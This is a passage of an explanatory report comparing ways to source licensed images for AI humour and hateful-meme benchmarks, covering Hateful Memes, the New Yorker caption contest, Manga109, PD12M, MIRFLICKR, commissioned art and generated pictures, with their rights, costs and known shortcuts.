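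For each candidate meme, annotators searched Getty's collection for a picture that preserved the meme's meaning and intent. If they found one, they placed the original text over it; if not, they dropped the meme. Different annotators then judged whether the result was hateful. For each hateful meme, the team also tried to make harmless versions by changing only the picture or only the text. After further quality checks, the dataset had exactly 10,000 memes, including the harmless versions. Facebook later added more test memes for a competition, so some papers give a total of about 12,000.

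Annotators spent 27 minutes per final meme, or 4,500 hours in total. At an illustrative $15 an hour, a benchmark of 1,000 memes made this way would cost about $6,750 in wages, plus Getty's fee.

The replacement rule must have removed many memes that depend on one particular picture. The joke about smell works with any photograph of a skunk, but no stock photograph can replace the man in "Is This a Pigeon?", because readers have to recognise the scene. The method also keeps the original captions, which Getty's licence can't cover. The copyright risk is small for short phrases, which are seldom protected, but larger for a page of comic dialogue.

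### What the licence allows

The licence let Facebook distribute the rebuilt memes, but the company's *Hateful Memes Dataset License Agreement*, as reproduced on Hugging Face, bars researchers from hosting the dataset, giving it to anyone else or building it into another dataset. They may print up to 100 images in publications, with credit to Getty. Facebook can order them to delete their copies at any time, and can end the agreement without a reason.

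The agreement also permits research only on detecting "manipulated media, images, audio and videos". Read literally, this may not cover detecting hate speech, the dataset's purpose. The wording may come from a licence for a different dataset. A team that negotiates its own licence should check that the licence names the intended test and lets other researchers keep their copies long enough to repeat that test.

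Despite these terms, Hateful Memes has lasted well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still uses 500 of its memes to test vision-language models.

### Do rebuilt memes resemble real ones?

*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's memes with 2,840 from Pinterest. Its classifier estimated that 15% of the Pinterest memes were just text and 7% were screenshots. Facebook's set contained only traditional memes with a caption over a picture. Facebook also supplied each caption as text, but a program has to read the captions of real memes from the image.

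The team then tested models trained on Facebook's memes. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Facebook memes, text supplied | Facebook memes, text read by software | Pinterest memes, text read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
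| CLIP with a trained classifier (no text supplied) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Kirk and colleagues report that Late Fusion scores 12 points lower on Pinterest memes than on Facebook's when software extracts the text in both sets. By their own figures, the drop is 9 points in that comparison, and 12 only when the Facebook memes are tested with their supplied text. MMBT-Grid and CLIP did slightly better on the Pinterest memes.

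These scores are weak evidence of a gap, because most of the models performed poorly. About 37% of the memes in each sample were hateful, so a program that called every meme hateful would get an F1 of 0.54, and only CLIP did better. The Pinterest labels were also rough, since the team counted a meme as hateful if it came from a search such as "offensive memes".

Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022), in *Feels Bad Man*, found a clearer failure when they trained a model on Facebook's memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan, an anonymous image board. The model detected only 24% of the hateful ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, was 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. The same type of model reached an AUC of 0.99 when trained and tested on 4chan memes.

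Jennifer and colleagues blame the artificial memes. But 4chan also has its own symbols and targets, so a model trained on real memes from another site might have failed too. Results on a newer benchmark, *FBHM*, support this second explanation. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made its 5,000 memes themselves, and models trained on Facebook's memes did little better than chance on them. FBHM's memes are also artificial, so the drop can't come just from moving to real memes. Adjusting the models with only 500 FBHM memes raised their scores by about 30 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty was unfamiliarity with the new collection.

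### A shortcut in the rebuilt memes

The harmless versions introduced a pattern unrelated to hate. A hateful meme often appeared alongside one harmless meme with the same picture and another with the same text. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) used perceptual hashes to find these groups of three, then labelled a meme hateful if it shared its picture with one of the others and its text with the other. This rule was about 98% accurate on such groups in the development data, and about 40% of the test memes belonged to such a group.

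Zhong combined the rules with a set of trained models and ranked first with an accuracy of 86.8%, although *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) names someone else as the overall winner. Trained annotators had scored 84.7% on an earlier test set. Zhong admits that the rules may not be practical in the real world.

Any benchmark with matched versions of an image, such as HumorDB, has this weakness if entrants can compare all the test items. A hosted test that shows the model one item at a time prevents it.

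### Agreements with publishers and artists

A publisher can offer work that people made to be funny, which stock photographs can't provide. Each week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of this contest into a benchmark of 704 cartoons. A model has to match a caption to its cartoon, pick the better of two captions, and explain the joke. In the 2023 results, the best model that was given the pictures chose the right caption from five 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people.

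The magazine's former cartoon editor, Robert Mankoff, is one of the benchmark's creators. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Humor in AI* that the magazine has used an online rating system since contest 530 and that its editors use the ratings to choose finalists. The researchers released the cartoons, captions and 284 million ratings from 365 contests.

The licences are less clear. Hessel and colleagues release their annotations under CC BY 4.0, which doesn't cover the cartoons. Slides by Zhang and colleagues list their dataset's licence as CC BY-NC 4.0 "for research only", but the standard licence allows any non-commercial use. A team making a similar agreement should get written confirmation from the magazine, and from any cartoonist who kept the copyright, that the licence covers the drawings.

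The contest provides captions and ratings that would otherwise be expensive, but only for one kind of humour. The magazine's staff remove offensive captions before the public rates them, so the benchmark can't test dark humour well. Hessel and colleagues call it a "narrow slice of humor". Researchers still use the contest, and *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) calls it a key resource.

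Manga109, from a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, relies on permission from individual artists instead. It contains 109 volumes of manga by professional artists (about 21,000 pages), which researchers can request for academic use. The artists keep their copyright. Companies can use a smaller set of 87 volumes, because not every artist agreed to commercial use. This is a good approach for a comics benchmark, since each artist can choose how widely to share their work and researchers still receive a fixed set of files. But the volumes date from the 1970s to the 2010s and are all Japanese, so they are a poor test of how well a model understands a meme from this year.

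### Replacing the picture with a description

A team that can't share a cartoon can describe it in words. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* for HumorBench, which has about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest and Cartoonstock, a commercial cartoon library. They link to the originals, but anyone who wants to use the Cartoonstock images has to license them.

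The descriptions make the test much easier because a person has already looked at the drawing and picked out the details a reader needs to understand the caption. On the *New Yorker* benchmark, a language model called T5-11B matched 70.8% of captions when people had described the cartoons, but only 51.8% when another model had described them. Current models interpret images much better than the ones in that experiment, so the gap may now be smaller. Descriptions are a good way to test reasoning about jokes, but they can't show whether a model would identify the important details in a drawing without help.

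### Commissioned pictures and consent

Paying artists for new comics gives a team the most control. The contract can permit every planned use, including sending the files to AI companies and publishing them. New comics can't have been in a model's training data before the team releases them. If an artist charged $100 for a two-panel comic, 1,000 comics would cost $100,000, about 15 times the annotation wages for the same number of rebuilt memes. Commissioned jokes may also differ from ones that people chose to share, because readers haven't already picked them out as funny.

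Researchers can make the memes themselves, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. Their four researchers spent about a month studying current memes, wrote a 40-page guide and chose 500 base memes from about 800 candidates. They then made ten versions of each meme, each aimed at a different group of people, to test whether a model protects some groups better than others. This is cheaper than commissioning 5,000 separate memes, but the benchmark has only 500 independent ideas. Making a meme also doesn't give a team rights to the photograph it uses.

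FHIBE, which Sony released in November 2025, is an example of collecting images with consent at scale. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, for measuring whether computer vision works equally well for different groups. The people photographed agreed to this use, received at least the local minimum wage, and can withdraw later. A humour benchmark could use the same terms for memes that show real faces, although the right to withdraw has the same drawback as any other removal right.

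FHIBE's photographs can't replace comics, though, because consent to appear in a fairness test doesn't cover appearing in a joke. A team that wants funny pictures of people has to show those people the caption before asking for consent.

### Public-domain art

PD12M is a collection of 12.4 million public-domain images for training image generators. It includes only works marked as public domain or released under CC0, which creators use to give up their rights. Spawning, the company that created it, hosts the files and keeps a record of versions, so users don't depend on old links. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* reports that none of the images were among about two billion opt-outs in the company's own registry.

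Spawning left out images whose licences require credit because it is unclear how an image generator could comply. A benchmark team can easily comply by listing the artist beside each picture, so it can choose from a larger and more recent range of work.

The team shouldn't simply take its cartoons from PD12M either. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* explains how the company reduced about 38 million images to 12.4 million. Spawning removed 8.7 million scanned documents, then small images, nudity, ethnic slurs and near-duplicates, and finally the half with the lowest scores for visual appeal. If the last step halved what was left, it removed about 12.4 million images, and the checks between the first and last steps removed about 4.5 million.

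Several of these steps probably removed material that a humour benchmark needs. Old satirical cartoons often survive as scanned magazine pages, which may have counted as documents. A model that scores pictures for their appeal may also rate a landscape painting above a crude political sketch. The original 38 million images would be a better place to look for cartoons.

Even a good selection of old cartoons would test different knowledge than new memes do. A model needs some knowledge of history to understand a cartoon about a forgotten minister from 1890, and the annotators may need it too. A model could do well on such cartoons and still misunderstand a new meme, or the reverse. Public-domain art is more useful for testing skills that haven't changed over time, such as following a sequence of panels or noticing that a person is in the wrong place.

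The public domain also varies between countries. A French cartoon published in 1925 is free to use in the United States, but if the artist died in 1960, copyright in France lasts until the end of 2030.

### Openly licensed photographs

Creative Commons licences cover more recent work. MIRFLICKR, which Leiden University has distributed since 2008, contains 25,000 Flickr photographs, and a later version has a million. Unlike MegaFace's creators, the MIRFLICKR team recorded each picture's title, creator and licence and published the photographers' names in a credit document, as LIACS Medialab's *The MIRFLICKR Retrieval Evaluation* explains.

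The Leiden team says none of the additional licence conditions rules out benchmarking. Non-commercial terms leave companies with the same doubt as XKCD's licence does. Those that have downloaded the collection include IBM, Microsoft and Google.

The team chose pictures with a high "interestingness" rating on Flickr, so the collection represents good photography rather than humour. Some humour is openly licensed, such as XKCD. But artists who choose such licences may differ from those who don't, and a benchmark made only from their work would leave out most popular comics.

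### Generated pictures

An image generator can produce a picture of almost any joke, and the team can record the prompt, the model and the date. For WHOOPS!, a benchmark from 2023, designers used image generators to create 500 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, such as Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. A model has to explain what is wrong in each picture. Generation avoids a copyright problem and also provides pictures that would be hard to collect otherwise, since a team could hardly find 500 real photographs like these.

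A team may know how a picture was made without knowing who has rights in it. In 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone doesn't make its writer the author of the resulting image. If nobody owns a picture, the team can share it but can't use copyright to stop others from training on it. A generated picture may also infringe someone else's copyright if it closely resembles a protected character. And a redrawn comic keeps the original joke, as the DALL-E 3 versions of Gudim's comics do.

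Artists may also object to generated images because many image generators were trained on scraped art, so a team that uses one to avoid scraping still relies on someone else's scraping. A generator trained only on licensed or public-domain pictures would address this objection, if its developer documents the training data well enough for the team to verify its sources.

Generated pictures can also distort the test. A malformed hand may make a scene look strange unintentionally, and a model may learn to associate a certain polished style with jokes. The team can reduce these risks by having people reject faulty pictures and by generating ordinary scenes in the same style. It would still need some real memes to check whether scores on generated memes predict scores on real ones.

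### Comparing the alternatives

The table assumes that a team wants to test whether models understand current internet humour. For other skills, the fourth column would look different.

| Alternative | Are the rights clear? | Can the team share the files? | Does it test current humour? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photographs (Hateful Memes) | Mostly, but not for the captions | Yes, if the licence allows it; users may not pass them on | Partly; loses jokes that need a specific picture | Licence fee and about 27 minutes per meme |
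| Publisher agreement (*New Yorker* contest) | If the agreement covers the drawings | If the publisher agrees | One magazine's style | Low if the publisher already collects captions and ratings |
| Artists' permission (Manga109) | Yes, for the agreed uses | On request | Depends on who agrees | Time spent contacting artists, and any fees |
| Written descriptions (HumorBench) | Easier than sharing the cartoons | Descriptions only | The reasoning, but not the seeing | Writing and checking each description |
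| Commissioned comics | Yes, with a good contract | Yes, with a good contract | Yes, if the artists know current memes | High |
| Public-domain art (PD12M) | Mostly, but varies by country | Yes | No | Low for the images, higher for expert annotation |
| Open licences (MIRFLICKR, XKCD) | Usually, if the uploader owned the work | Yes, with credit and within the licence terms | Only where artists chose open licences | Low |
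| Generated pictures (WHOOPS!) | Uncertain | Usually | New jokes, but not famous memes | Low per picture, plus design and checking |
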